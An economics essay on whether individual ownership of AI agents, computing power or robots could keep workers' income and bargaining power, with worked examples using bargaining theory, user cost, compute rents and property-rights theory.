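# Can individual ownership of AI agents preserve workers' bargaining power?

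## What it means to own an AI agent, and what it would give a worker

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work with little supervision. For instance, it can handle a customer's complaint by looking up the order, deciding on a refund, writing the reply and updating the accounts. Employers pay people to do such work, and as agents take over more of it, the money may go to whoever owns the agents. Several writers and company leaders have therefore proposed that individuals should own the agents, or related assets such as the computers they run on, so that people still receive an income when employers no longer need their labour.

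The usual objection is that a firm that could hire a worker's agent could also get one of its own, so it would have no reason to pay the worker. The answer depends on what the worker actually owns, which is less than the phrase "my agent" suggests, and on what ownership is supposed to achieve. An agent might bring its owner an income. It might also give its owner bargaining power, meaning the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose something if the owner refused a deal. Most of the proposals understate how easily an agent could provide one without the other.

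### What an individual can own today

A freelance bookkeeper might use an agent to match invoices to payments for a dozen small businesses. The agent consists of a model (the trained network that reads and writes), the computing power to run it, her instructions and stored data (such as how she treats late payers and three years of corrections), and the accounts it may use. Those accounts include her clients' bank feeds and her own login with the model supplier, the company that makes and licenses the model.

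If the model comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, she does not own it and cannot buy it. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* gives a customer a "non-exclusive right to access and use" the service for as long as the contract runs. Because the right is non-exclusive, her clients can sign the same agreement. OpenAI may also change the service during the contract. If an update makes it materially worse, the company notifies her, and she has five business days to decide whether to leave, with thirty days' notice.

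The supplier can also end the relationship. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend or close the accounts of users who break its rules, according to the *OpenAI Terms of Use* recorded by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents. Anthropic goes a little further. It may cut a user off if providing the service "is no longer viable for us", usually with notice but in some circumstances without, according to ConductAtlas' *Claude.ai Terms of Service* (2026).

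She could download a model instead. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a suitable machine can then run a copy that no supplier can switch off. A laptop can be enough. The programmer Simon Willison titled a post of 3 November 2026 *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*. Qwen is a family of downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Running a downloaded copy is the closest an individual can currently come to owning a model, but everybody else can download the same file, which is a weakness for anyone hoping to earn a living from it.

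A worker who buys the hardware owns her computing power as ordinary property, but the hardware is expensive. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine on how people might stay economically relevant as AI advances, looks forward to a powerful graphics chip in every home but concedes that good ones still cost a great deal. Data centres run models more cheaply by pooling requests from many users, a saving unavailable to a machine that serves one household. The series also describes an awkward middle period in which a system able to do most of a skilled job costs around $20,000 a year. A company would pay that to replace an employee, but few employees could afford it for themselves.

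Her claim is strongest over the instructions and data. OpenAI's *Business Terms* let customers keep their ownership rights in their input and assign them OpenAI's rights, if it has any, in the output. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* likewise let individual users keep their rights in their input. But both clauses apply only "as between you and OpenAI", so they don't resolve a dispute between the bookkeeper and a client who thinks the invoice history belongs to the client. Even when users own the material, OpenAI's terms for individuals, as ConductAtlas quotes them, allow the company to use content to provide and maintain its services, and bar users from building competing models out of the output.

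The account is the part of an agent that a worker can least treat as her property. OpenAI forbids customers to share logins and forbids business customers to buy, sell or transfer API keys, the codes that give a program access to the model. Its *Services Agreement* expressly permits her to build the model into her own application and offer that application to clients, so she can sell the agent's work. Selling the agent itself is harder because a buyer would have to open a new account and connect the worker's instructions and data to it.

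Suppliers also decide which software a customer's login may be used with. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*, Anthropic's terms bar people from using a Claude subscription's login tokens to power outside agents such as OpenClaw, although the company said it would not cancel accounts over this. Her clients granted the access to the bank feeds and can revoke it.

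In *The most important thing about your Robot*, the technology writer Steve Sammartino calls people who own a robot but not the code and models inside it "digital tenants". That roughly describes the bookkeeper. She owns a laptop and a folder of instructions, and she rents most of the rest unless she settles for a downloaded model.

### What the proposals would change

The proposals differ mainly in which part of this bundle they would put into private hands. Drago and Laine start with the instructions, the data and the model's loyalty. Developers now train models to suit a company's idea of good behaviour, but Drago and Laine want each model closely tailored to a single user. This could create "an economy of agents", each tied to one person. The agents would earn that person an income by drawing on the person's judgement, taste and unwritten knowledge, and the state would tax the person's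 income, not the agents' activity. Drago and Laine also call for open-weight models, cheaper local computing, individual control over data, and a ban on AI systems owning assets or sitting on company boards. Their company, Workshop Labs, tried to put the idea into practice by helping people pass their skills to private AIs they control. It later joined the AI company Thinking Machines.

On the *All-In* podcast in 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wondered whether the future might hold "universal basic compute" instead of a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future model, GPT-7, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, TechSpot reported. "You own like part of the productivity," he said, as quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. Resale would require a looser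 contract than OpenAI now gives its business customers, who are not allowed to pass on even an API key.

By 2026 Altman's idea had broadened. The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* dates the change to an interview on 30 April, in which he said he no longer believed in basic income as strongly as he once had. He wanted collective ownership, which "could be in compute or in equities or something else", a remark that Weeks quotes and then criticises in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. Earlier that month OpenAI had published a policy paper with a similar proposal for a national wealth fund, partly seeded by AI companies, that would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to citizens, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*. Under that plan, citizens would have a claim on a fund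 that holds shares in companies that run agents, rather than owning agents themselves.

Other proposals concern physical machines. In *Can Capitalism Survive the Robot Age?*, Hansmann proposes that households buy warehouse robots, self-driving taxis and delivery drones, or fractions of them, and lease them to industry through online marketplaces. He expects one warehouse robot to bring its owner roughly $25,000 a year after costs. A tax credit would cover 30 to 40 per cent of the price. He would also abolish the tax rule that lets companies write off such machines early, hoping that leasing a citizen's robot would then cost firms less than buying their own.

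*Robot Operation License (alternative to UBI)*, a contributor's proposal on the website 2050.earth, would let anyone own robots but give individuals the licences to run them. Each person would receive a fixed number of licences, which only humans could hold and nobody could sell, and firms would have to rent them.

Sammartino's version needs no new law. In *The AI Mini Me* he imagines a job applicant who arrives with seven trained agents and asks for a salary to match, much as a tradesman brings his own tools. He thinks an employer will probably claim any agent that an employee builds on company systems with company data, and he does not know who should keep the improvements that a personal agent gains on the job.

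Richard Freeman, a labour economist at Harvard, would give workers a stake in the firm rather than ownership of an agent. In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, written when professors worried that online university courses would replace them, he argues that workers should hold shares or options in the companies that employ them, or take part of their pay from profits.

### Income and the power to refuse

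Freeman's case rests on a thought experiment, some version of which underlies most of these schemes. Suppose someone builds a machine that does your job well enough to earn what you earn. If you own the machine, you keep your earnings and get your time back. If somebody else owns it, they collect what used to be your pay and you have to look for worse-paid work. Freeman concludes that whether the technology helps or hurts you depends on who owns it.

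Within its assumptions, this story is hard to dispute. But it assumes that there is only one machine for each worker and that the machine keeps earning the worker's old pay. It ignores the possibility that an employer acquires a second machine, and it doesn't distinguish between two things a worker might want from ownership.

One is that money keeps coming in. This is what concerns Hansmann, who fears that without wages nobody will be able to buy what the robots make. For that purpose the source of the money hardly matters, and a dividend, a lease payment or a government cheque would all do. The complaint that Weeks makes about stakes in compute belongs here too: they do not pay the rent, and cash does. (A slice that its holder could resell, as Altman first described it, would escape this complaint, at whatever price the market offered.)

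Owning an agent is also meant to ensure that people with power still need the worker. Drago and Laine care about this more than about the money. They expect governments and companies to look after people as long as people supply something those institutions want, and they fear what will happen once people no longer do. A monthly payment from a fund would not reassure them much, since the fund pays whether or not anybody needs the recipient.

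The American argument over public stakes in AI companies was about the same difference. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take 50 per cent of companies such as OpenAI. His team chose that figure to give the public decision-making power, according to Cappelletti and Kim (2026) in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*. Altman told Sanders that he favoured public equity but could not support 50 per cent. By July he was floating 5 per cent, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. A 5 per cent stake would entitle the public to 5 per cent of any dividend but give it too few votes to control a company's decisions.

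### A wage bargain with an agent in it

Economists have a standard way of working out what a worker can get from a bargain, which goes back to a paper that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Each side has a fallback, meaning what it gets if no deal is made. A deal is worth making only if the job produces more than the two fallbacks put together. The worker then receives the fallback plus a share, β, of the excess:

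wage = worker's fallback + β × (value of the job − worker's fallback − firm's fallback)

The share β lies between 0 and 1 and stands for everything else that makes one side a stronger negotiator, such as patience. (Nash's rule picks the wage that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. With equal strength that means an even split, and β generalises the rule to unequal strength.)

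Suppose a job is worth $100,000 a year to the firm. The worker could earn $40,000 elsewhere, and the firm has nobody else to do the job, so its fallback is zero. The excess is $60,000. If β, the worker's share of the excess, is one half, the worker gets $30,000 on top of the $40,000, for a wage of $70,000. The firm keeps the other $30,000, and it agrees to this wage because it would lose that amount if the worker left.

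Now an agent comes on the market that can do the job, but less well than the worker. If the firm used the agent, it would have 50 left after paying for it. The excess shrinks to 100 − 40 − 50 = 10, and the wage falls to 40 + 5 = 45. The worker still produces 100, but is paid 25 less because the firm could use the agent, even if it never does. Freeman likewise says that once a machine can do a task more cheaply, the task goes to the machine unless people accept less. In this example, the worker keeps the job only while the agent would leave the firm with less than 60, because above that no wage suits both sides.

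Suppose the worker also owns an agent, which serves other customers and brings in 20 a year whether or not the worker takes the job. A worker who refuses the job now has 40 + 20, and one who accepts it has the wage + 20, so accepting is still worth the wage minus 40. The firm would still lose 5 if the worker refused, so the wage stays at 45. The worker's total income rises from 45 to 65, but that is still less than the 70 the worker earned before any agent existed.

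The result would be different if taking the job meant giving up the agent's earnings, perhaps because the employer insists on exclusive service. The earnings would then count as part of the worker's fallback. Agent income of 8, lost on the first day of work, would raise the fallback to 48 and the wage to 49. The worker would still do better with the ordinary wage of 45 plus the 8 from the agent. If the agent earned 20, there would be no deal, because the two fallbacks would add up to 110.

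Steady agent income can raise the wage, even though the worker keeps that income with or without the job, by helping the worker build savings and wait for a better offer. A worker with six months' expenses in the bank can turn down a first offer that one with rent due on Friday would take. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that when two parties take turns making offers, the one who minds delay less gets the larger share. In the formula, patience raises β. Savings may also raise the fallback, if a longer search turns up a better job.

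Patience raises a worker's wage much less once the firm can use an agent instead. Before the agent, there was an excess of 60 to divide, and a rise in β from 0.5 to 0.6 would have lifted the wage from 70 to 76. With the agent available, the excess is 10, and the same rise lifts the wage from 45 to 46. Even a worker with endless patience and a β of 1 would get only 50, because at any higher wage the firm does better with the agent. The firm can probably also wait more comfortably, with an agent doing part of the work in the meantime. Savings therefore help a worker most in a dispute when the firm has no good substitute for the worker, and the proposals assume that this situation is ending.

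The wage would return to 70 if the worker owned the only agent the firm could use in their place. The worker could then withhold the agent along with their labour, which would reduce the firm's fallback to 0. But a model supplier might rent the firm an agent that is nearly as good, worth 45 instead of 50. Withholding the worker's agent would then lower the firm's fallback by only 5, and the worker would recover half of that, for a wage of 47.5. If the supplier's agent were just as good as the worker's, the worker would recover nothing.

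| Situation | Firm's fallback | Wage | Worker's total income | Firm's loss if the worker refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent exists | 0 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Firm can use an agent worth 50 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| The same, and the worker's own agent earns 20 elsewhere | 50 | 45 | 65 | 5 |
| Worker withdraws the only agent the firm could use | 0 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Worker withdraws it, but the firm can rent one worth 45 | 45 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 7.5 |

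Withdrawing an agent restores a worker's wage only to the extent that the firm cannot replace the agent, and much of the bookkeeper's agent is easy to replace. Her clients can license the same model on the same non-exclusive terms and rent the same chips. They may find it harder to replace her three years of corrections, a customer who will deal only with her, or a permission that the law gives only to individuals. Replacement would certainly be harder if every other bookkeeper withdrew at the same time. In each case, her bargaining power depends on how much worse off the client would be without what she owns.

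## What an agent can earn when firms can buy the same one

Even if the bookkeeper gains little by withdrawing her agent, she might earn something by hiring it out. How much depends on what it would cost others to offer the same service, which is easiest to see with a machine with a known price.

In Hansmann's example, a warehouse robot brings in $60,000 a year by working 2,000 hours at $30 an hour, and its owner keeps $25,000 after maintenance and marketplace fees. Hansmann also wants manufacturers to build robots to open standards, so that owners can list them on any marketplace. That would stop a single marketplace from trapping owners, but it would also leave a warehouse with no reason to prefer one household's robot to another's, or to a robot of its own.

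### How competition sets the hire price

Economists call the yearly cost of having a machine available its user cost:

user cost = price × (interest rate + yearly loss of value) + running costs

The user cost includes interest even when the owner pays cash, because the money could have earned interest elsewhere. The loss of value comes from both wear and the arrival of better machines. Hansmann gives no price for his robot, so this example assumes that it costs $50,000 and loses a quarter of its value each year, with interest at 8 per cent and upkeep of $10,000 a year. The user cost is then $50,000 × (0.25 + 0.08) + $10,000 = $26,500 a year, or $13.25 for each of the 2,000 hours.

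At $30 an hour, the owner would take in $33,500 a year more than that. But a neighbour, a leasing company or the warehouse itself can buy the same robot, and a newcomer will offer it at $28 to win customers. Existing owners must match that rate or leave their robots idle. Since $28 is still very profitable, people keep adding robots and the rate keeps falling until it reaches about $13.25, where buying a robot earns no more than lending out the money at 8 per cent. If the rate drops below that, owners stop replacing worn-out robots until a shortage pushes it back up.

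At $13.25 an hour, the owner collects $26,500 a year and spends $10,000 on upkeep, while the robot loses $12,500 in value. That leaves $4,000, the normal return on $50,000. A household that wanted $60,000 a year from robots would need fifteen of them, which would cost $750,000.

Hansmann's figures imply running costs of $35,000 a year, compared with the $10,000 assumed here. With his costs, the rate would settle at $25.75, much closer to his $30. The owner would still keep only $4,000, because the higher rate would just cover the higher costs.

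He also sees "upside as utilization grows". An owner who finds extra hours for one robot earns more. But if every robot worked 4,000 hours a year and upkeep doubled to $20,000, the user cost would be $36,500 a year, or about $9.13 an hour. Competition would pull the rate down to that level, so the warehouses would get the benefit of the longer hours.

If too many households buy robots at once, the rate could also fall well below $13.25 and stay there until enough of the robots wear out. Once people have bought their robots, running them is worthwhile at any rate that covers the upkeep, which is $5 an hour in the original example.

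### Where a purchase credit ends up

A tax credit of 35 per cent, the middle of Hansmann's range, changes the sum as follows.

| | No credit | 35% credit |
|---|---|---|
| Price the owner pays | $50,000 | $32,500 |
| Interest at 8% | $4,000 | $2,600 |
| Loss of value at 25% | $12,500 | $8,125 |
| Upkeep | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| User cost per year | $26,500 | $20,725 |
| User cost per hour | $13.25 | $10.36 |

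If enough households use the credit to supply all the robots that firms want, competition lowers the rate to the households' new, lower user cost of about $10.36. The warehouse then saves $5,775 a year on each robot. The household's return shrinks to $2,600 because it has less of its own money in the machine.

A family without savings would get even less. Hansmann makes the credit refundable so that such families can take part, and expects banks to lend them the rest. But a family that borrows $32,500 at 8 per cent owes $2,600 in interest in the first year, which is all the robot earns after its other costs.

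The credit would be worth much more to a household if few others had it. Firms would still buy most robots at full price, the rate would stay near $13.25, and each credit would amount to a gift of $17,500. Hansmann's proposed pilot could therefore be misleading. He would try the credit on 10,000 logistics robots and publish data on how much they work. A pilot that small probably wouldn't move the rate, so its owners would keep money that owners in a national scheme would pass on to the warehouses. His cap on the credit per taxpayer would slow the process, but he hopes for tens of millions of owners.

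### An agent that costs nothing to copy

With software, the purchase price almost disappears from the formula. Anyone who has the bookkeeper's instructions can copy them for nothing, and suppliers charge for the model by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. The user cost of her agent is therefore nearly all running cost. She has no $50,000 invested in it, so she does not even get the robot owner's $4,000. (She can still charge for work she does herself, and perhaps for knowledge that only her agent contains.)

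Running costs can also change quickly. The *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, from the AI price-benchmark company Silicon Data, measures the average price customers pay for a million tokens, giving more weight to the models they use most. It fell about 18 per cent in a week, from $0.79 on 14 November 2026 to $0.65 on 21 November. If one client's monthly invoices took 20 million tokens, the bill would have fallen from $15.80 to $13. The bookkeeper could keep the $2.80 only until a rival with the same agent charged less.

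The 18 per cent drop covers only one week, and the index also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, so individual models may not have become that much cheaper. A lower price per token also doesn't guarantee a lower bill. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of who will have access to capable agents, points out that complex tasks use more tokens and that better models usually cost more per token. But even an expensive agent gives its owner no advantage over rivals who can run the same one at the same cost.

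### When computing power runs short

The argument so far assumes that anyone who wants another robot or agent can get one. If supply can't keep up with demand, the hire price stays above user cost, and owners collect the difference as a scarcity rent. Owners of AI chips earned such a rent in 2026.

In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster of GPUs, the graphics processors on which most AI models run, to buying drugs. According to CFi.CN's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from June, the price of a one-year lease on an H100, an older Nvidia chip, had risen from $1.70 an hour to $2.35. Providers had no chips left to rent on demand. A buyer who ordered 1,000 new chips faced a wait of 12 to 15 months, so new competitors could do little to bring rents down for about a year.

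A household that already owned chips would have gained from the shortage, but one that bought during it might not have. The price of a scarce machine rises with the rent it brings in. If the warehouse robot could earn $30 an hour indefinitely because nobody could build more, it would earn $50,000 a year after upkeep. Investors who wanted an 8 per cent return, plus a quarter of the price each year to cover lost value, would bid the robot up to about $151,500. A buyer at that price would earn only the normal return. The gain would go to whoever owned the robot before the price rose, or to the manufacturer. If the shortage then ended sooner than expected, the buyer would have paid $151,500 for a machine that anyone could get for $50,000.

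Data-centre contracts suggest that the industry does not expect the present shortage to last. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), customers pay about $40 million a year for a megawatt of AI computing under contracts of three to six months, more than $20 million under recent three-year contracts, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million under five-year contracts. Building that megawatt costs $8.6 to $11.4 million a year when spread over five years, so the cheapest five-year contract covers little more than construction at best.

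The average five-year contract at Nscale, a data-centre company, pays $13.45 million a year. If the short-term price lasted for a year and the customer could resell that first year at $40 million, the other four would cost only about $6.8 million each, less than the cost of construction. This calculation probably exaggerates the expected fall in prices, because sellers will take a lower price for a customer who cannot leave, and they may have signed some of the contracts before rents rose. Still, few sellers would commit for five years at such prices if they expected $40 million a year throughout.

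The market showed signs of turning by late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus over the previous few weeks.

### Whether the rent could last

A chip shortage ends when factories catch up with demand, but some economists have asked whether advanced AI would make computing power permanently scarce. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy in which AI grows ever more productive while the stock of computing power stays fixed. In this model, how well the owners of computing power do depends on how it limits production.

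In one version, producers combine computing power with other inputs, and customers want only a certain amount of the product. As the technology improves, producers need less of the other inputs to make that amount with the same chips. Under competition, the chip owners' income, or rent, is proportional to what producers spend on those other inputs, so it also falls. If the two kinds of input matter equally, each doubling of productivity cuts the rent to a quarter. In Song's simulation, the rent fell from about 64 units to practically nothing, even though the supply of chips had not grown.

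In the second version, computing power limits how much anyone can produce, and customers always want more than that. They bid against each other for the output, so the rent persists, and in the simulation it rose from about 446 units to 607. The units are arbitrary and Song did not fit the simulation to real data, so only the directions of change matter. The shortage of 2026 looks more like this version, but it would create a lasting rent only if demand exceeded capacity for as long as people kept building data centres.

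Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, are much more optimistic about hardware's share of income. They expect that once AI can do all essential work, the share going to physical capital, including computers and robots, will approach 100 per cent, while the shares going to human labour and AI software will approach zero. Software can spread to whatever hardware exists, so hardware eventually limits what the economy can produce. They assume that software cannot easily make up for missing machines, that each input earns roughly what it contributes, and that AI stays under human control. They say software's share may soar for a while before falling.

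Even if robot owners receive a large share of national income, the return on each robot need not be large. Growiec and his co-authors expect people to keep building hardware as fast as the economy grows. With enough robots in the world, their owners could receive nearly all its income while each $50,000 robot still earned about $4,000. Most of the money would go to people who owned a great many robots. The same paper cites a Gini coefficient of 0.75 for American wealth, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. For ownership of publicly traded shares, the figure is above 0.9.

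A government could also make hardware scarce on purpose. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal by Larsen and others for countries to cap the production of robots and computing power, sell permits to build them to the highest bidder, and pay the proceeds to citizens. The cap would create a lasting rent, but the auction would collect it for the public before any robot reached its owner. A household that bought a robot would pay for the permit in the price and earn the normal return. (Reserving licences for individuals, as the contributor to 2050.earth proposed, would send the rent to them instead.)

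### What the model supplier takes

A shortage of good models can also keep prices above cost. Suppose the computing behind one client's monthly accounts costs $10 and the supplier of the best model charges $25 for it. Every bookkeeper who uses that model pays $25, so competition among them brings the hire price down to $25. The supplier makes $15 and the bookkeepers make nothing. If the supplier raises its charge to $30, the clients pay $30. If another company offers an equally good model for $12, the bookkeepers all switch and the clients pay $12.

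*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) separates the competitive return on robots, which anyone can build more of, from a lasting licence fee that the owner of the AI model collects. In the main simulations, the fee is about an eighth of the economy's output. It reaches a quarter if it grows with automation, and approaches half in an extreme case. A country that imports its AI pays this fee abroad.

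Wossnig assumed the size of the fee rather than estimating it from data. His simulations show what would happen if model owners kept that much pricing power, but competition may reduce it. Silicon Data tracks more than 200 open models and over 120 proprietary ones. Many are poor substitutes for the best model, though, and Silicon Data warns that a model can stay on price lists after most of its users have left.

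Sharp and colleagues expect suppliers to offer basic agents cheaply to attract users, then charge more for versions that plan better or make fewer mistakes. A worker who pays for the premium version may win better-paid jobs, but part of the extra pay goes to the supplier through the higher subscription, and rivals can buy the same upgrade. A worker who downloads a model instead avoids the subscription but needs computing power and engineering skill to run it well, and firms usually have more of both.

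Wossnig expects the lasting surplus to go to whoever owns the models, while Growiec and colleagues expect it to go to whoever owns the machines. Who gets it depends largely on competition among model suppliers. If several companies keep offering models of similar quality, they will undercut each other and the licence fee will shrink, but a company that stays well ahead can charge more. The bookkeeper owns neither a leading model nor much hardware, so she would not receive the surplus either way.

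### When clients trust one agent more than another

An agent with a good record might command a higher price than an unknown agent running on the same model. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) studied this in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* by simulating a freelance marketplace where all the workers were AI agents. In each round, an agent either bid for jobs or trained to improve a skill. The platform awarded jobs based on price and reputation, with somewhat more weight on reputation, which depended on the agent's past performance.

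A good reputation brought in more work, and it was worth more to an agent than it would be to a person, because an agent can take on several jobs at once. A bookkeeper with an excellent reputation runs out of hours and has to turn clients away, which leaves work for her competitors. When the researchers let agents do more jobs in parallel, those with the best reputations took a disproportionate share of the market.

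Work was spread more evenly among agents when there were more types of job. The Gini coefficient for the distribution of work fell from 0.70 with one type to 0.24 with 64, because the platform kept a separate reputation for each type and agents could find niches. Owning a trusted agent could therefore be lucrative, but in a market for routine work, most owners' agents would probably attract few clients.

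Agents in the simulation also often undercut one another. Chiu and his co-authors ran a version in which eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed for 100 rounds. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, took the largest market share. It won 93 per cent of the time, and its winning bids averaged 55 per cent of the client's posted budget. In another experiment, the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, and agents used them to undercut their rivals. Across a range of market rules, winning bids in later rounds averaged 61 per cent of the budget when agents could see past prices and 71 per cent when they could not.

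Better instructions also helped agents compete. The researchers wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to assess its own skills, study its rivals and plan ahead. Agents that used it won about one and a half times the market share of agents with standard prompts. But a competitor who obtained the prompt could use it too.

The simulation leaves out the cost of computing, so it cannot show how far above user cost a trusted agent's price would settle. Chiu and colleagues also suspect that reputation would matter much less if clients could easily check the work. Bookkeeping clients can easily verify that an invoice matches a payment, but they would find it harder to tell whether the agent was right to give a late payer another month.

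### Paying people in computing power

Under Altman's "universal basic compute", people would receive any scarcity rent without having paid an inflated price for the hardware. Suppose everyone got 1,000 hours a year on an H100. At the hourly rental price of $3.10 that Silicon Data reported in late November 2026, the allotment would be worth $3,100. A person who wants only 200 hours could use those, saving $620, and sell the other 800 for $2,480. Someone who needs 3,000 hours would have to buy only 2,000, saving $3,100.

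Apart from fees and the trouble of selling, both are as well off as if they had received a cheque for $3,100. To match the $25,000 that Hansmann hopes a robot will earn, each person would need about 8,000 hours at the same price, which is nearly a year of one H100 running day and night.

A ban on resale would make the gift less useful, because the person who wants 200 hours would be left with 800 that she values at little or nothing. Song compares cash with a grant that people may not resell and finds that, for the same cost to the government, recipients can do at least as well with the cash, because they can spend it on computing. The one advantage of direct provision in his model is that it is the cheapest way to ensure that everybody uses some minimum amount of AI, if that is the government's aim.

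Growiec and his co-authors nevertheless want to forbid people to transfer their stakes in a universal capital scheme, because otherwise the scheme would stop reducing inequality. A government could reconcile the two positions by letting people sell this year's computing hours but not their right to next year's. People would have money to spend, and nobody could buy up a whole town's future allotments when its residents were short of money.

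Unlike a fixed cheque, an allotment changes in value with the market, and how it changes depends on the unit. A billion tokens would have been worth $790 on 14 November and $650 a week later. The fall may be far steeper over longer periods. Wossnig reports an estimate by Dave Friedman, a critic of token taxes, that token prices have fallen roughly two-hundred-fold a year. If that continued, tokens worth $1,000 would be worth $5 a year later.

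The hourly rental price of a particular chip has held up better. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that cloud companies post for chips of different ages. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 an hour to $1.06, even though the period included a severe shortage. If a household had rented out one such chip around the clock, its yearly revenue would have fallen from about $15,500 to $9,300. The median for chips released between 2020 and 2023, a group that includes the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60.

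The newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, partly because more powerful chips joined it. The selection of listings changes from month to month, so these medians are only a rough guide to what one owner would have earned. Still, they suggest that an allotment tied to one generation of hardware, such as Altman's slice of the computing behind GPT-7, would lose much of its value as that hardware aged.

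A fixed share of a data centre that kept replacing its chips would last longer, though somebody would have to pay for the replacements. It would also give people some protection against losing work to AI, since it would pay more when demand for computing was high, which might be when agents were taking over the most jobs. But it would give them little bargaining power. If one recipient refused to sell her computing hours, the buyer could get the same hours from a cloud company for the same $3.10.

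## When a firm rents a worker's agent and when it buys its own

Once competition has pushed a warehouse robot's hire price down to its user cost, the warehouse pays $13.25 an hour whether it rents or buys. Firms still care who owns the machine, because the owner can make decisions about it that the contract doesn't cover. Economists have built a theory of the firm on this point, which helps predict when a firm would want a worker to own the agent and what the worker would gain.

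### What the contract leaves out

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defines ownership as residual control, the right to decide what happens to an asset in situations the contract doesn't cover. In the paper's example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. The book sells out, and the contract doesn't cover a second printing. Whoever owns the press decides whether to run it again, and can ask a good price for doing so.

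The value of that right depends on the other side's alternatives. The publisher can try another printer, but a power plant built next to a coal mine has fewer options. In an example from Hart (2018), the plant later wants coal that leaves less ash, and the mine can demand a very high price for switching. A plant owner who foresees this danger, which economists call hold-up, may avoid depending on the mine even though the nearby coal would be the efficient choice.

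Hold-up discourages any effort that a contract cannot specify. Suppose the bookkeeper could spend $3,000 worth of her time teaching an agent how builders bill their customers. The improvement would save one builder $5,000 and a second, smaller builder $4,000. No contract can specify how well she teaches the agent, so she has to bargain for her reward afterwards, and the two sides split each saving equally.

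If she owns the agent, she collects $2,500 from the first builder and $2,000 from the second. The total of $4,500 is more than the $3,000 of work it takes to improve the agent, so she does the work. If the first builder owns the agent, she cannot offer it to the second. She gets $2,500 at most, and only if the first builder still needs her to run it. She would lose money, so she leaves the agent as it is and both builders miss the savings.

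Now suppose the first builder's work matters most. It could spend $3,000 sorting old records and connecting its systems to the agent, which would save it $5,000. If the bookkeeper owns the only agent that fits, she can claim half the saving. That would leave the builder $2,500, less than the work costs, so it won't do it. If the builder owns the agent and can run it alone, it keeps the full $5,000 and does the work. Grossman and Hart conclude that ownership should go to the side whose effort matters more, where that effort isn't covered by the contract. By that reasoning, a firm should rent the agent when the worker's teaching matters most and buy it when the firm's own preparation does.

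The arrangement that the two sides "should" choose here is the one that leaves them the most to share in total. Grossman and Hart assume that they agree on it at the outset, with one paying the other if necessary. The basic theory sets aside the problem that a worker without savings may be unable to buy an agent even if she would be its best owner.

### The yacht anybody can charter

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership of an asset as a single power, the power to exclude other people from using it. Their example involves a chef, a skipper and a tycoon who entertains on a luxury yacht. The chef can learn, at a cost of 100, a style of cooking that would be worth 240 to the tycoon and nothing to anyone else. Many other people could do the skipper's job.

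If the skipper owns the yacht, all three must agree before anyone gains, and each gets a third of the 240. The chef's share would be 80, less than the 100 his training would cost him, so he doesn't train. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef can replace the skipper and split the 240 between them. The chef's share is then 120, which more than covers the training, so he trains.

The skipper's 80 comes entirely from owning the boat, since anyone could do his job. Hart and Moore don't consider a charter, but suppose an identical yacht is available for 12. The chef and the tycoon can now make 228 without him. Hart and Moore divide the gains by the Shapley value, which pays each person the average of what he adds across all the orders in which the group could form. The skipper adds something only if he joins last, which happens in a third of the orders. He then saves the group the 12 it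 would have spent on the charter, so his share is a third of that, or 4.

| If the chef has trained | Skipper, who owns a yacht | Chef | Tycoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other yacht exists | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| An identical one costs 12 | 4 | 118 | 118 |
| An identical one costs nothing | 0 | 120 | 120 |

In the bottom row, the skipper still owns a fine yacht but has no leverage. In the top row, he has a lot of leverage, but the chef foresees this and refuses to train, so the skipper gets nothing either. To profit from an irreplaceable yacht, he would have to promise the chef a better share before the chef trains, and make that promise binding.

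A firm that wants bookkeeping done can run a standard model on rented chips, much as anybody can charter a yacht. A worker who owns such a model is in the skipper's position in the lower two rows of the table. Her record of one client's habits may be harder to replace, more like the only yacht in the area.

Two of Hart and Moore's other results favour firms. The first is that assets that are useless apart, such as a lock and its key, should have a single owner. An agent set up to do one company's accounts is useless without that company's records and systems, which the company won't sell, so it makes sense for the company to own the agent too. The second is that someone who is easy to replace and makes no investment of her own should have no control over the asset. That describes someone who buys a standard agent and hires it out. A worker has a much better claim if the agent is no use to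 anyone without her, because Hart and Moore would then give her ownership even if someone else made the investment.

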